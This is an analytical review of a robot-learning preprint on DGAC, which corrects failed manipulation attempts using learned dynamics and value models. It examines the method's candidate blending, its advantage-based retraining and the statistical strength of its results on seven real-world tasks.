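The search can be slow because it happens after the action has failed. Chen and colleagues report that their models evaluate about four predicted outcomes a second, so scoring twenty candidates one after another would take five seconds. That is far too long while a drink is slipping out of a gripper, but it hardly matters afterwards.

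### Finding a similar success

DGAC scores the failed state with the value model and shortlists states with similar values from successful attempts. It uses the shortlisted state that looks most like the failed one as the reference.

Matching on appearance alone could easily pick a state from the wrong stage of the task. In the wiping task, the robot holds the sponge near the edge of the table twice, once on the way to the stain and once when putting the sponge back. The two moments look almost the same apart from the stain, but they require different actions. The value model should score the later moment much higher because the task is nearly done, so a shortlist based on value distinguishes them.

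If the reference fails either the value threshold or the similarity threshold, DGAC makes no correction.

The value threshold probably has the useful side effect of placing most corrections earlier in a failed attempt, when the robot's prospects still looked about as good as in a success and 30 steps of different movement could still have saved the attempt. The last states of a failure score close to −1, and no state in a successful attempt should score anywhere near that, so DGAC will usually find no match once the drink is lying on its side.

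The preprint gives no values for the thresholds or the number of candidates DGAC generates, so it is hard to say how strict the thresholds are. The project website still listed the code as "Coming Soon" in September 2026. Until the code is released, anyone reproducing the method has to find these settings by trial and error on a real robot.

### Where the candidates come from

If the robot samples the current policy again after a failure, the new actions may repeat the mistake. Sampling again with different noise would be the easiest way to get alternatives, but if the policy has learned to close the gripper two centimetres to the left of the drink, most of its samples will do the same.

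As an invented example, suppose 1% of the policy's samples would rescue the attempt. Twenty samples would then include at least one rescue only 18% of the time. If the share were 30%, they would almost always include one. Raising the share of good samples therefore helps much more than drawing a few more.

In *DexWAC*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried resampling with simulated robot hands. They drew several action chunks from an unchanged policy and executed the one that a learned critic (a kind of value model) scored highest. The average success rate over eight tasks went from 65.5% to 66.6%, a gain well within the variation between runs.

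Resampling can work much better when the samples differ from one another. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested resampling in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each step they sampled four actions from a language model, predicted the result of each with a world model, and scored the predictions with a value model. Taking the highest-scoring action won 66.4% of games, compared with 56.9% for taking the most common of the four. Samples in a text game can be quite different commands, such as going to the sink or opening a cabinet, whereas samples from a robot policy trained on 25 demonstrations are probably much more alike.

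If DGAC instead copied the action recorded at the reference state, it could send the gripper to the wrong place. That action comes from a successful attempt, but it fits the scene of that attempt. The actions are absolute positions, so if the drink stood three centimetres further right in that attempt, the copied action would send the gripper three centimetres too far right.

DGAC's solution is to blend the two. At every step of flow matching, it runs the policy twice on the same partly formed action chunk, once with the observations from the failed state and once with those from the reference. Each run gives a flow-matching velocity (not the speed of the gripper), and DGAC mixes the two:

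v = (1 − w)·v_current + w·v_reference

For each candidate, DGAC draws the weight w at random between 0.1 and 1. The reference therefore always has some influence, slightly more than half on average.

Since the policy derives each velocity from its estimate of the clean chunk, mixing the velocities is the same as heading for a weighted average of the two clean chunks:

x̂ = (1 − w)·x̂_current + w·x̂_reference

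Suppose the drink is 30 centimetres along the counter, but without correction the policy would close the gripper at 28. In the reference, the drink is at 33 centimetres and the policy correctly closes the gripper there. Blending the two actions with w = 0.4 closes the gripper at 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 33 = 30 centimetres, which is correct for the current scene, although neither original action would be.

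By the same arithmetic, blending would fail if the drink in the reference had stood at 25 centimetres. Every blend would close the gripper between 25 and 28, further from the drink in the failed scene than the original mistake. In this simplified picture, blending works only if the right action lies between the two that DGAC starts from. This is much less of a problem when the reference scene is nearly identical to the failed one, because a weight close to 1 is then safe.

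Blending two good actions can also produce a bad one. If the policy would reach around a carton on the left in the failed scene and on the right in the reference, an even mix may send the arm straight into the carton. With a weight of 0.9 on the reference, the arm would still go mostly to the right, so drawing many different weights helps. DGAC also depends on its dynamics model to predict the collision and on its value model to give the result a low score.

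In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) blended two separately trained policies in the same way. They proved that if two estimates of the correct direction have different errors, some weighted average is at least as accurate as the better estimate, and usually more accurate. For example, if one estimate is 0.04 too high and the other is 0.06 too low, weighting the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4 cancels the error.

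In their simulated tests, blending two policies sometimes raised the success rate substantially. On a cup-placing task, one policy succeeded 42% of the time and the other 62%, while the best blend reached 86%. The best weight varied from task to task, and blending did little when one policy was poor. On a task where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 76% of the time, no blend beat the better policy.

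The proof doesn't directly cover DGAC, because it assumes that both estimates have the same target. DGAC blends one policy's outputs for two different scenes, and an output that is right for the reference scene may be wrong for the current one. To choose a weight, Cao and colleagues tested up to nine on each task and kept the one with the most successes. DGAC has no such trials, so it uses predicted outcomes to choose a weight for each failed state.

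### Choosing one candidate

This example of a correction uses invented numbers and a single coordinate. The value model scores the failed state at 0.42. At one step of flow matching, the policy's velocity is 0.10 for the current scene and 0.30 for the reference. DGAC draws three weights and gets three candidates.

| Weight w | Blended velocity | Value of the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14 | 0.44 |
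| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.28 | 0.51 |

DGAC keeps the candidate with w = 0.5. A weight of 0.2 barely changes the failed movement, so the predicted outcome is only slightly better than the failed state. A weight of 0.9 follows the reference so closely that the gripper might overshoot the drink.

In the real procedure, DGAC repeats the blend for all 600 numbers in the chunk at every step of flow matching, until the noise becomes a finished action. The value model then scores only the state predicted for the end of the chunk.

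The published selection rule compares the candidates only with each other. If the three values had been 0.30, 0.35 and 0.38, DGAC would have kept the 0.38 candidate even though all three were predicted to make things worse than the failed state. DGAC compares the candidate with the failed state only when the policy retrains, because an action's advantage depends on the values before and after it.

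The chosen chunk replaces the executed one in the training data, but the images that follow it stay the same. They still show the drink hanging crooked, since the robot never made the better movement. This mismatch doesn't interfere with training, because the policy learns from each pair of state and action chunk separately.

### Trying the corrections on the robot

Correction could fail if the predicted values had little to do with what happens on a real table, so Chen and colleagues tested them by executing candidates directly from 30 failed states. The robot recovered 19 times (63%) with the highest-ranked candidates, 10 times (33%) with the median candidates and once (3%) with the lowest-ranked candidates.

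This test is probably the best evidence that DGAC's ranking works. The three sets of candidates came from the same generation process, so better candidate generation can't explain the differences. The gap between 19 and 10 would be unusual if the ranking were meaningless, and the gap between 19 and 1 would be extremely unusual. The test also evaluates the dynamics and value models together by what the robot achieved, without using either model to score the result.

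The exact recovery rate is much less certain, because 19 recoveries from 30 states are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 46% and 78%. In this test, 11 of the 30 best corrections didn't work, and DGAC can't identify which ones, so the policy will learn from those too.

Chen and colleagues also did not formally rerun the original policy from these 30 states. It had failed in each of those attempts, but its actions are partly random, so a second try might have succeeded from some of the same states. DGAC's 19 recoveries would be a huge improvement if the original policy had recovered only 3 times, but if it had recovered 12 times, much of DGAC's apparent success would come from simply trying again. The median candidates can't serve as this comparison because they are already blends with a successful reference.

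It makes sense that the ranking was so good at spotting the worst candidates. In the text game, Gao and colleagues compared 195 pairs of actions, after estimating each action's chance of success by continuing the game from it. They used the true next state, so any ranking error had to come from the value model. It put the better action first in 57% of pairs, not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

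The model was more accurate when the gap between the two values was larger. It was right 53% of the time in the half of the pairs with the smaller gaps, and 71% of the time in the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none, and the model ranked 11 of these correctly.

If DGAC's value model behaves similarly, it can reliably tell a hopeless correction from a good one but is close to guessing between its two best candidates. That may be good enough, since training needs a correction that works, even if a slightly better one was available. But the size of the gap between candidates is useful information, and DGAC ignores it when it picks the winner, whether the lead is 0.20 or 0.001. Gao and colleagues give a comparison more influence on training if gaps of that size have matched real outcomes in the past.

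### Training on other choices

An action that rescues one attempt is useful only if the policy learns from it. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the improvement process with different corrections and measured success on the five Stretch tasks, with 75 trials for each version. Four versions used DGAC's own candidates and differed only in which one was added to the training data. In one of these, GPT-5, a vision-language model from OpenAI, chose the candidate.

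| Correction used for training | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DGAC's highest-valued candidate | 64 | 85.3% |
| Candidate chosen by GPT-5 | 48 | 64.0% |
| No correction | 47 | 62.7% |
| Action copied from the reference | 44 | 58.7% |
| Candidate with the median value | 43 | 57.3% |
| Random candidate | 39 | 52.0% |
| Candidate with the lowest value | 36 | 48.0% |

Badly chosen corrections did worse than no correction, which had a 62.7% success rate. This was true of copied actions, median candidates, random candidates and the lowest-valued candidates. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and even the 11-success gap between no correction and the lowest-valued candidates is borderline. But all four did worse, and there is a good reason to expect this.

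A correction goes into the training data as an example for the policy to learn from. Failed states are rare in that data, so a correction may be nearly the only example of what to do with a crooked grasp. If it's wrong, the policy has few other examples to learn from. This could explain why training on median candidates didn't help. Although a third of them worked when the robot tried them, the policy also learned from the two thirds that failed.

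The results for copied actions also vary between tasks, which partly fits the explanation about mismatched scenes. In the socks task, where the socks' positions vary, copying succeeded in 6 of 15 trials, compared with 10 without corrections. In the microwave task, where the drink always starts inside the microwave, copying succeeded in 11 trials, compared with 9 without corrections. Basketball fits less well, because the ball's position also varies but copying did slightly better than no correction. With 15 trials per task, these differences are only weak evidence.

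GPT-5 had nine more successes than random choice, but its corrections were no more useful than leaving the failures alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that a vision-language model can recognize a plausible correction, but that fine adjustments require predicting the physical outcome. This seems reasonable when the choice is between two movements that differ by a centimetre. However, GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current one would choose.

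The 16-success gap between DGAC and GPT-5 is hard to attribute to chance in the trials. But training the same policy twice on the same data can also give somewhat different results. Repeating the training several times for each row would show how much of the gap comes from this variation.

The text game results independently support the idea that a policy can learn from a model's judgment of actions that nobody executed, provided the judgment is good enough. Gao and colleagues played 500 games and labeled the preferred action at 8,042 decisions, using predicted outcomes and their values. One round of training on these labels, with no reward from the game, raised the policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. When they instead used the most common of the four sampled actions as the label, with the same data and number of updates, the rate was 56.9%.

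### The trouble with taking the highest score

Choosing the highest score favours candidates whose scores are too high by accident. Suppose twenty candidates are equally good, with a true value of 0.50, and the models' estimates are typically off by 0.05 in either direction. (The numbers here and in the next paragraph are invented.) The highest of the twenty scores will average about 0.59, so DGAC would record an improvement that isn't there.

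If all the candidates are equally good, this does little harm to the choice itself. It does more harm when the models are less accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose one ordinary movement has a true value of 0.55 and the models score it almost perfectly. Twenty unusual movements each have a true value of 0.40, with estimates that are typically off by 0.10. The best score among the unusual movements will again average about 0.59, so one of them will usually beat the better, ordinary movement, and generating more candidates makes the problem worse.

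DGAC's dynamics model is another source of accidental high scores. Its prediction for a loosely held drink can differ from one run to the next. DGAC predicts only one outcome per candidate, so a risky candidate can score highest because that prediction happened to be favorable. Averaging several predictions per candidate would reduce this risk but require more computing.

Liu and colleagues note in *DexWAC* that choosing the best of several candidates can amplify the critic's ranking errors, which may partly explain why their success rate rose by only about one point. But their candidates all came from the unchanged policy, so a lack of good candidates could explain the small gain just as well.

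Chen and colleagues respond to the objection by comparing advantages, the estimated gains in progress from each action chunk, across failed, corrected and successful attempts. If DGAC were badly overestimating its corrections, the corrected attempts should have higher advantages than real successes. Instead, their advantages mostly overlapped with those of the successes or were slightly lower, while the failed attempts had low advantages. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is limited.

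The comparison would reveal only very large overestimates. Suppose a typical success has an advantage of 0.16 and a correction has a true advantage of 0.05. If the models overestimate the correction's advantage by 0.10, their estimate is 0.15. This is still just below the typical success, so the comparison would not reveal the error, even though it makes up two thirds of the estimate.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the advantage estimates come from the same models that selected the corrections. If the value model wrongly gives a crooked grasp a high value, it will choose corrections that lead to that grasp and then give them a high advantage. The same weakness affects their map of the predicted states, in which the corrected outcomes move away from the failures and toward the successes, because those outcomes are also predictions.

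The 30-state test is much stronger evidence because a real robot determined the results. It shows that the ranking is still useful despite errors in the scores. It doesn't measure how inflated the winning scores are, which would require comparing the predicted values with how often the corrections worked.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2026 survey, concludes that related methods that search repeatedly through imagined outcomes are most useful when replanning, uncertainty estimates or some form of verification keeps the model's errors under control. DGAC can't replan, because the attempt is already over, and its selection rule doesn't use uncertainty estimates. Its similarity thresholds partly limit the model's errors by keeping the search near situations where the robot has succeeded before.

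Corrections are tested only after retraining, when the policy makes its next 20 attempts. If the policy learned a bad correction in the first round, the robot will probably fail in a similar way again and DGAC can make another correction, but a bad correction from the second round stays in the final policy.

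## Retraining the policy, and the work people still do

Correcting the failures is the fourth of six steps in a round of improvement:

1. The robot attempts the task 20 times with its current policy, and a person labels each rollout as a success or a failure.
2. The successes join the 25 demonstrations in one dataset, and the failures go into another.
3. The researchers fine-tune the dynamics and value models on all the data collected so far.
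4. DGAC searches the failed rollouts for states it can correct, and replaces the executed action chunk at each one.
5. Every chunk in both datasets gets a positive or negative label, depending on its advantage.
6. The policy trains on the labeled chunks for 30,000 steps.

In the last step, Chen and colleagues retrain the policy from the weights it had before it was first trained to imitate the demonstrations, not from its current weights. One round therefore affects the next only through the data.

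### Labeling the chunks

For a chunk of *H* = 30 steps that starts in state o_t, the advantage, or estimated gain in progress, is

Â = (r_t + … + r_{t+H−1}) + V(o_{t+H}) − V(o_t)

where V is the value model's score. The rewards are zero until the attempt ends, so for most chunks the advantage is just the value afterwards minus the value before.

In the invented example of a correction, the failed state scored 0.42 and the best candidate's predicted outcome scored 0.58, so the correction's advantage is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. If the chunk the robot executed led to a state that scores 0.30, that chunk's advantage would be 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. The robot's cameras recorded the state after the executed chunk, but the dynamics model only predicted the state after the correction.

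Chen and colleagues set the cutoff at the 70th percentile of the advantages, so the top 30% of chunks get the positive label. If the cutoff in the example were 0.10, the correction would be a positive training sample.

The cutoff catches some bad corrections. If every candidate makes things worse, even the best one has a negative advantage and will almost certainly get a negative label. But it can't catch a correction whose predicted outcome is too optimistic, because the overestimate also raises the advantage.

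Good chunks can also get negative labels, because the share of chunks labeled positive is fixed. All demonstration chunks count as positive when the policy first trains on them, but in later rounds they have to meet the same cutoff as other chunks.

The formula also seems to favour the end of a task. The value targets rise slowly at first and quickly near the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a chunk in a successful attempt gains 0.03 if it starts 250 steps before the end and 0.24 if it starts 40 steps before. A good way of opening the microwave could therefore fall below the cutoff while an ordinary placement of the drink clears it. The value model's estimates should jump when the robot gets past a difficult step, which may partly offset this bias.

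### Training on the labels

The policy takes the label as an extra input, alongside the images and the wrist position. During training, it learns to produce chunks that match the label, positive or negative. When the robot runs, the label is always set to positive.

This approach comes from CFGRL, a method that Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. Suppose the robot often ends up with a crooked grasp on the drink. In 70% of the recordings it lifts the drink anyway, and in 30% it lets go and grips again. A policy that simply copied the recordings would grip again 30% of the time. Now suppose 80% of the chunks that grip again get the positive label, but only 10% of those that lift do. Among the positive chunks, the share that grip again is

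(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

so a policy trained on the labels would grip again about 77% of the time. Frans and colleagues proved that a policy of this kind is at least as good as the one that collected the data, as long as the advantages are accurate and a higher advantage never makes a positive label less likely.

CFGRL can also strengthen the effect after training. It hides the label from the network for a tenth of the training samples, so that the network also learns how to act without one. To generate an action, it then mixes the two flow-matching velocities:

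v = (1 − w)·v_unlabeled + w·v_positive

DGAC blends the velocities for two scenes in the same way, but in CFGRL the weight can be larger than 1. A weight above 1 moves the action further from the average behaviour than the positive label alone would. In the example, a weight of 2 squares the 0.8 and the 0.1, which raises the share that grip again to 96%. The proof assumes exact sampling, and Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation.

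Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to real robots in *π∗0.6*. Their method, RECAP, trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The policy takes text as input, so the label is "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Frans and colleagues set the cutoff at zero and adjusted the weight, whereas Amin and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for each task and normally kept the weight at 1, because high weights can produce aggressive movements.

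DGAC follows RECAP in using an adjustable cutoff but labels corrections differently. RECAP's corrections come from human experts and always get the positive label, whereas DGAC's get it only if they qualify.

### Weighting instead of labeling

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, is an older way to use the same scores. It gives the policy no extra input. Instead, it changes how much each recorded action counts in training, by giving it the weight

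exp(Â / β)

where β is a constant chosen before training. With β = 0.1, a chunk with an advantage of 0.16 has a weight of about 5, and one with an advantage of −0.12 has a weight of about 0.3. The better chunk counts roughly 16 times as much. The weights can become extremely large, so Peng and colleagues cap them to keep training stable.

Amin and colleagues object that AWR effectively ignores much of the data. A policy with labels also trains fully on the bad chunks, so it can learn from them how the robot moves without later repeating those actions.

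The evidence mostly favours labels. Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with a version of AWR that used the same kind of policy network, on 17 simulated tasks. CFGRL did better on 14, worse on two and equally well on one. When Amin and colleagues trained a robot to fold T-shirts and shorts, AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked much more slowly than it did with labels. On the Stretch tasks, however, RECAP without its expert corrections had only one more success than AWR in 75 trials.

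### Actions that nobody took

Labels and weights can make a recorded action more or less likely, but they can't add one that is missing from the recordings. If no recording shows the robot letting go of the drink and gripping it again, the 30% in the calculation above becomes zero, and multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero.

Real networks are a little more flexible than this, because a policy can produce a movement between two recorded ones or apply what it learned in a similar state. But if the robot always closes its gripper too far to the left, learning which attempt was least bad won't reliably teach it to close the gripper in the correct place.

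Another solution is to make many more attempts, some of which may work by luck. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts per round at folding T-shirts and shorts, with no expert corrections. Success exceeded 90% after the first round. But their policy had been pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations, and it already succeeded most of the time before that round.

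DGAC has only 20 attempts per round, and its first policy fails more than half of them. So few attempts are unlikely to produce the right action by chance, so DGAC adds new actions to the data before labeling. Without these corrections, the success rate was only 62.7%, which suggests that they account for much of DGAC's advantage.

### Success after each round

Chen and colleagues measured success on the five Stretch tasks before the first round and after each of the two rounds. The last column shows the expected number of failures in another 20 attempts with that policy.

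| Policy | Successes in 75 trials | Success rate | Expected failures in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 31 | 41.3% | 12 |
| After round 1 | 57 | 76.0% | 5 |
| After round 2 | 64 | 85.3% | 3 |

The first round added 26 successes, far too many to be due to chance. The second added seven, which could be due to chance, but a smaller gain is to be expected because the second round had only about five failures per task to correct, compared with twelve in the first. A third would have about three, and people would still have to reset and label just as many attempts. Each round therefore probably improves the policy less than the one before, for the same amount of human work.

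Chen and colleagues ran only two rounds, so it is unknown whether success would keep rising, level off or fall in later rounds. Progress can be uneven from one round to the next. When Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of RECAP on box assembly, the number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but rose to about twice the original figure after the second.

### What people do for each task

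Each new task requires 25 demonstrations, plus a scene reset and an outcome label for each of the 40 rollouts. The seven tasks together require 175 demonstrations and 280 labeled rollouts, not counting the trials used to measure success. The value model also needs outcome labels for roughly 400 practice attempts, but the robot makes those only once.

The labels contain very little information, just 40 yes-or-no answers per task, and labeling requires no skill at operating the robot.

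Judging whether the robot succeeded can still take some attention. In the socks task, both socks must end up in a closed drawer, so a photograph of the final scene isn't enough. In the sweeping task on the Franka arm, the robot fails if it keeps sweeping after all the objects are in the dustpan, so someone has to watch the attempt or a recording of it.

Resetting can be more work than labeling. After a successful attempt at the socks task, someone has to open the drawer, take out the socks and put them back on the table. The wiping task needs a new stain for every attempt.

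The website's phrase "without human intervention" is therefore accurate only if "intervention" means an operator taking control during an attempt, as it often does in robotics. The revised preprint says more clearly that the policy learns from failures "without human-provided corrective actions".

### A stricter meaning of self-improvement

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding standard in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey published in October 2026. They separate the system that performs a task from the procedure that improves it. A robot improves itself if it meets three conditions:

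- The improvement procedure produces and keeps the changes, and no human writes them into the system.
- The changes depend on what happened when the robot acted, either in the real world or in a physics simulator.
- The robot scores higher afterwards on an evaluation that the improvement procedure cannot read or alter.

DGAC arguably meets all three. People label the data, but they don't edit the policy. The corrections are predictions, but they start from real failures, and the success rate rose in real trials. The 25 demonstrations needn't count against it, because they come before the robot is supposed to start improving itself.

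However, Zhou and colleagues also rank systems from L0 to L5, and this ranking is stricter. L0 includes any system whose lasting changes depend on people intervening or labeling during improvement. By that rule, DGAC belongs at L0 because it needs labels to identify which rollouts to correct, and RECAP belongs there too. Amin and colleagues describe their system as "not fully autonomous" for similar reasons, and Chen and colleagues list the reliance on human labels as a limitation.

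If the robot could judge its own attempts reliably, DGAC would probably qualify for L1, which covers improvement at a single task by a fixed procedure. Each round also updates the dynamics and value models that produce the corrections, but Zhou and colleagues don't count retraining such models by a fixed recipe as a change to the procedure. To reach L2, the robot would have to change the recipe, for example by finding a better cutoff than the 70th percentile and using it in later rounds. L3 and L4 require gains that carry over to other tasks, and at L5 each new version of the procedure must also produce better improvements than the last.

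Automatic labels would have to be quite accurate. A program that labels 90% of attempts correctly would label about one of the 12 failures in the first round as a success. The policy might then copy that failed attempt, the value model would learn to score it highly, and DGAC could use it as a reference when correcting other failures. Zhou and colleagues warn that such labeling errors can carry over into later rounds.

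The robot would also have to decide whether to keep each new policy. DGAC replaces the old policy with the retrained one without comparing them. A robot working alone would need to detect a decline, and 20 attempts are too few to do so reliably. At the success rates measured after the first and second rounds, the two policies would succeed about 15 and 17 times out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

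## Results on seven real-world tasks

Chen and colleagues ran each policy 15 times on each task.

### The tasks

Five of the tasks used the Stretch. In the microwave task, the robot has to move a drink from a closed microwave to a plate. In the socks task, two socks lie on a table near an open drawer, and the robot has to put both in the drawer and close it. The colours and positions of the socks vary, and a basket stands on one side of the table or the other, sometimes with a sock in it. In the kitchen task, a vegetable starts either in a pan or in the sink. The robot has to press a button to open a rice cooker, put the vegetable inside and close the lid.

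The wiping task starts with a sponge on the left or right of a table and a stain near the middle. The robot has to wipe the stain away and put the sponge back. In the basketball task, the robot has to pick up a ball from a small sofa and drop it through a mini hoop so that it lands in a box.

The other two tasks used the Franka arm. In the box task, the robot puts an object into a box, and the positions of both vary. In the sweeping task, it picks up a brush, sweeps several 3D-printed objects into a dustpan and puts the brush down. It fails if it puts the brush down too early or keeps sweeping after the last object is in.

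| Task | Robot | Demonstrations only | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socks | Stretch | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Kitchen | Stretch | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| Microwave | Stretch | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| Wiping | Stretch | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) |
| Basketball | Stretch | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Box | Franka | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) |
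| Sweeping | Franka | 4 of 15 (26.7%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |

The success rate rose on all seven tasks after the two rounds. If the rounds had made no difference, each rate would have been no more likely to rise than to fall, and all seven would have risen less than 1% of the time.

The gains on individual tasks are less certain. Those on socks, wiping and basketball are significant at the usual 5% level by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, so luck alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The gains on the other four tasks are not significant. A policy that starts at 7 successes out of 15 has to reach 14 for its gain to be significant, and the kitchen and microwave policies reached 12. The robot probably did improve at those four tasks, but 15 trials are too few to show it for each task separately.

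The robot's final score on the box task was lower than on any Stretch task, although the box task sounds like the easiest of the seven. The method may work less well on a fixed arm like the Franka, or the low score may be due to chance. Successes on the two Franka tasks together rose from 11 in 30 trials to 21, which would be unusual if the method made no difference. This is reasonable evidence that the method helps on a second robot, but little evidence of how much.

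### The headline figure

Across the seven tasks, the robots succeeded in 42 of 105 trials before the two rounds and 85 of 105 after them, which are the headline figures of 40.0% and 81.0%. The total of 105 is partly inferred, because Chen and colleagues state the number of trials per task only for the Stretch. The Franka percentages all fit 15 trials per task as well.

A policy with a true success rate of 81% would not succeed exactly 85 times in every set of 105 trials. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If many laboratories ran this experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

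The usual formula for *n* trials with an observed success rate p̂ is the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of research on robot hands, also uses:

(2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 85 successes in 105 trials, the formula becomes (173.8 ± 16.2) / 217.7, or 72% to 87%. The same calculation for 42 successes gives 31% to 50%.

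The two intervals are far apart, and chance alone would produce a difference of 43 successes less than once in a million experiments. The size of the gain is less certain, plausibly anywhere from about 28 to 52 percentage points, so "roughly doubled" is a fair description, and the decimal places in 40.0% and 81.0% mean very little.

### Comparison with other methods

Chen and colleagues compared DGAC with six alternatives on the Stretch robot. One was behavior cloning, which produced the starting policy. The other five were each given two rounds of 20 rollouts to improve it. Like DGAC, SWIM uses a dynamics model trained on human video. AWR and RECAP favour the better actions in the recorded data. RISE adds rollouts generated by its video model to the training data, and LPB (Latent Policy Barrier) uses a dynamics model to steer the robot back toward states in the demonstrations.

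The table gives successes out of 15 for each task.

| Method | Socks | Kitchen | Microwave | Wiping | Basketball | Total of 75 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 31 | 41.3% |
| SWIM | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 49.3% |
| LPB | 8 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 45 | 60.0% |
| AWR | 8 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 45 | 60.0% |
| RECAP | 9 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 46 | 61.3% |
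| RISE | 13 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 57 | 76.0% |
| DGAC | 13 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 64 | 85.3% |

DGAC succeeded 18 more times than RECAP. If the two final policies were equally good, a gap that large would appear about once in a thousand experiments. DGAC's leads over AWR, LPB and SWIM are larger.

DGAC's lead over RISE is only seven successes, which could easily be luck. If both policies had a true success rate of 81%, a gap of seven or more in either direction would appear nearly one time in five. DGAC did at least as well as RISE on every task, which is mildly encouraging, but the two tied on socks and were one success apart on microwave and basketball. Three of the seven extra successes came from the kitchen task.

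The website's description of DGAC as "best among all baselines" matches the scores, but the trials don't establish that DGAC is better than RISE. If the true rates are 85.3% and 76.0%, an experiment would need about 280 trials per method, or 56 per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even a tie with RISE would be a decent result for DGAC, because its models evaluate about four predicted outcomes a second, compared with 0.6 for RISE. But RISE also predicts the outcomes of actions, so a tie would suggest that having a dynamics model matters a lot to the scores and that DGAC's way of searching for corrections adds little.

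SWIM succeeded six more times than behavior cloning in 75 trials, a difference well within chance. Chen and colleagues take this improvement as a sign that dynamics learned from human video are useful, but it is also weaker evidence than they suggest.

### How fair the comparison is

Chen and colleagues ran all the alternatives themselves and had to rebuild or modify several. SWIM has no public code, and its developers had tested it on short tasks such as opening a drawer, so they wrote their own version and added a way to choose intermediate goals for longer tasks. LPB was designed for diffusion policies, so they adapted it to their own policy, which uses flow matching, a different way of turning noise into actions. For RISE, they fine-tuned the published video model on their robot's rollouts.

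These changes seem reasonable, and some probably helped the other methods. For example, LPB used DGAC's value model to speed up its search for goals. But researchers nearly always know their own method better than the ones they compare it with, and they have more reason to keep adjusting it when it fails. A modest disadvantage of this kind could account for the nine-point gap between RISE and DGAC, but it would have to be very large to account for the 24-point gap between RECAP and DGAC.

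RECAP and RISE also ran without the human corrections they can use. Chen and colleagues left these out so that no method had help the others lacked, which is the right comparison for someone who wants to avoid supervising the robot. A laboratory that already has an operator on hand would instead want to know whether an hour of expert corrections improves the robot more than an hour spent resetting scenes for DGAC, which nobody has tested.

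### The test on π0.5

The comparisons above all use the researchers' own small policy, so the corrections might help only weak policies. To check this, Chen and colleagues also applied DGAC to π0.5, a Physical Intelligence policy already trained on a large amount of robot data. π0.5 has about three billion parameters, at least thirty times as many as the researchers' own policy.

| Policy | Socks | Kitchen | Microwave | Wiping | Basketball | Total of 75 | Success rate |
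|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 9 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 47 | 62.7% |
| π0.5 with RECAP | 10 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 51 | 68.0% |
| π0.5 with DGAC | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 66 | 88.0% |

RECAP's gain of four successes could be due to chance. DGAC had 15 more successes than RECAP, and a gap that large would appear less than 1% of the time if the two policies were equally good.

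DGAC beat RECAP by 18 successes with the small policy and by 15 with π0.5. Testing both policies partly repeats the main experiment, which makes these results some of the best evidence for DGAC in the preprint. The two comparisons used separate training runs and separate rollouts, so luck would have had to favor DGAC twice to explain both results.

The small policy finished with 64 successes and π0.5 with 66, although π0.5 started 16 ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest that human video combined with learning from failure can make up for much of the robot data used to train π0.5. That may be right, but both policies were also approaching the maximum score, where differences are hard to see. Harder tasks would better test whether the larger policy still has an advantage.

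Chen and colleagues call DGAC "policy-agnostic" based on this test, which covered only two policies. Both use flow matching, which DGAC needs to blend actions, so a policy that produces actions in another way would need a different method of generating candidates. The website also says that the rise from 40% to 81% happened "across multiple policy backbones", but both figures come entirely from the small policy.

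### How many trials are enough

Fifteen trials per task is ordinary for the field. Abuelsamen found a median of 15 among papers on robot hands that gave a number of real trials per task or condition. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical in 13 recent papers on robot policies. None of the 13 reported confidence intervals, and Chen and colleagues don't either.

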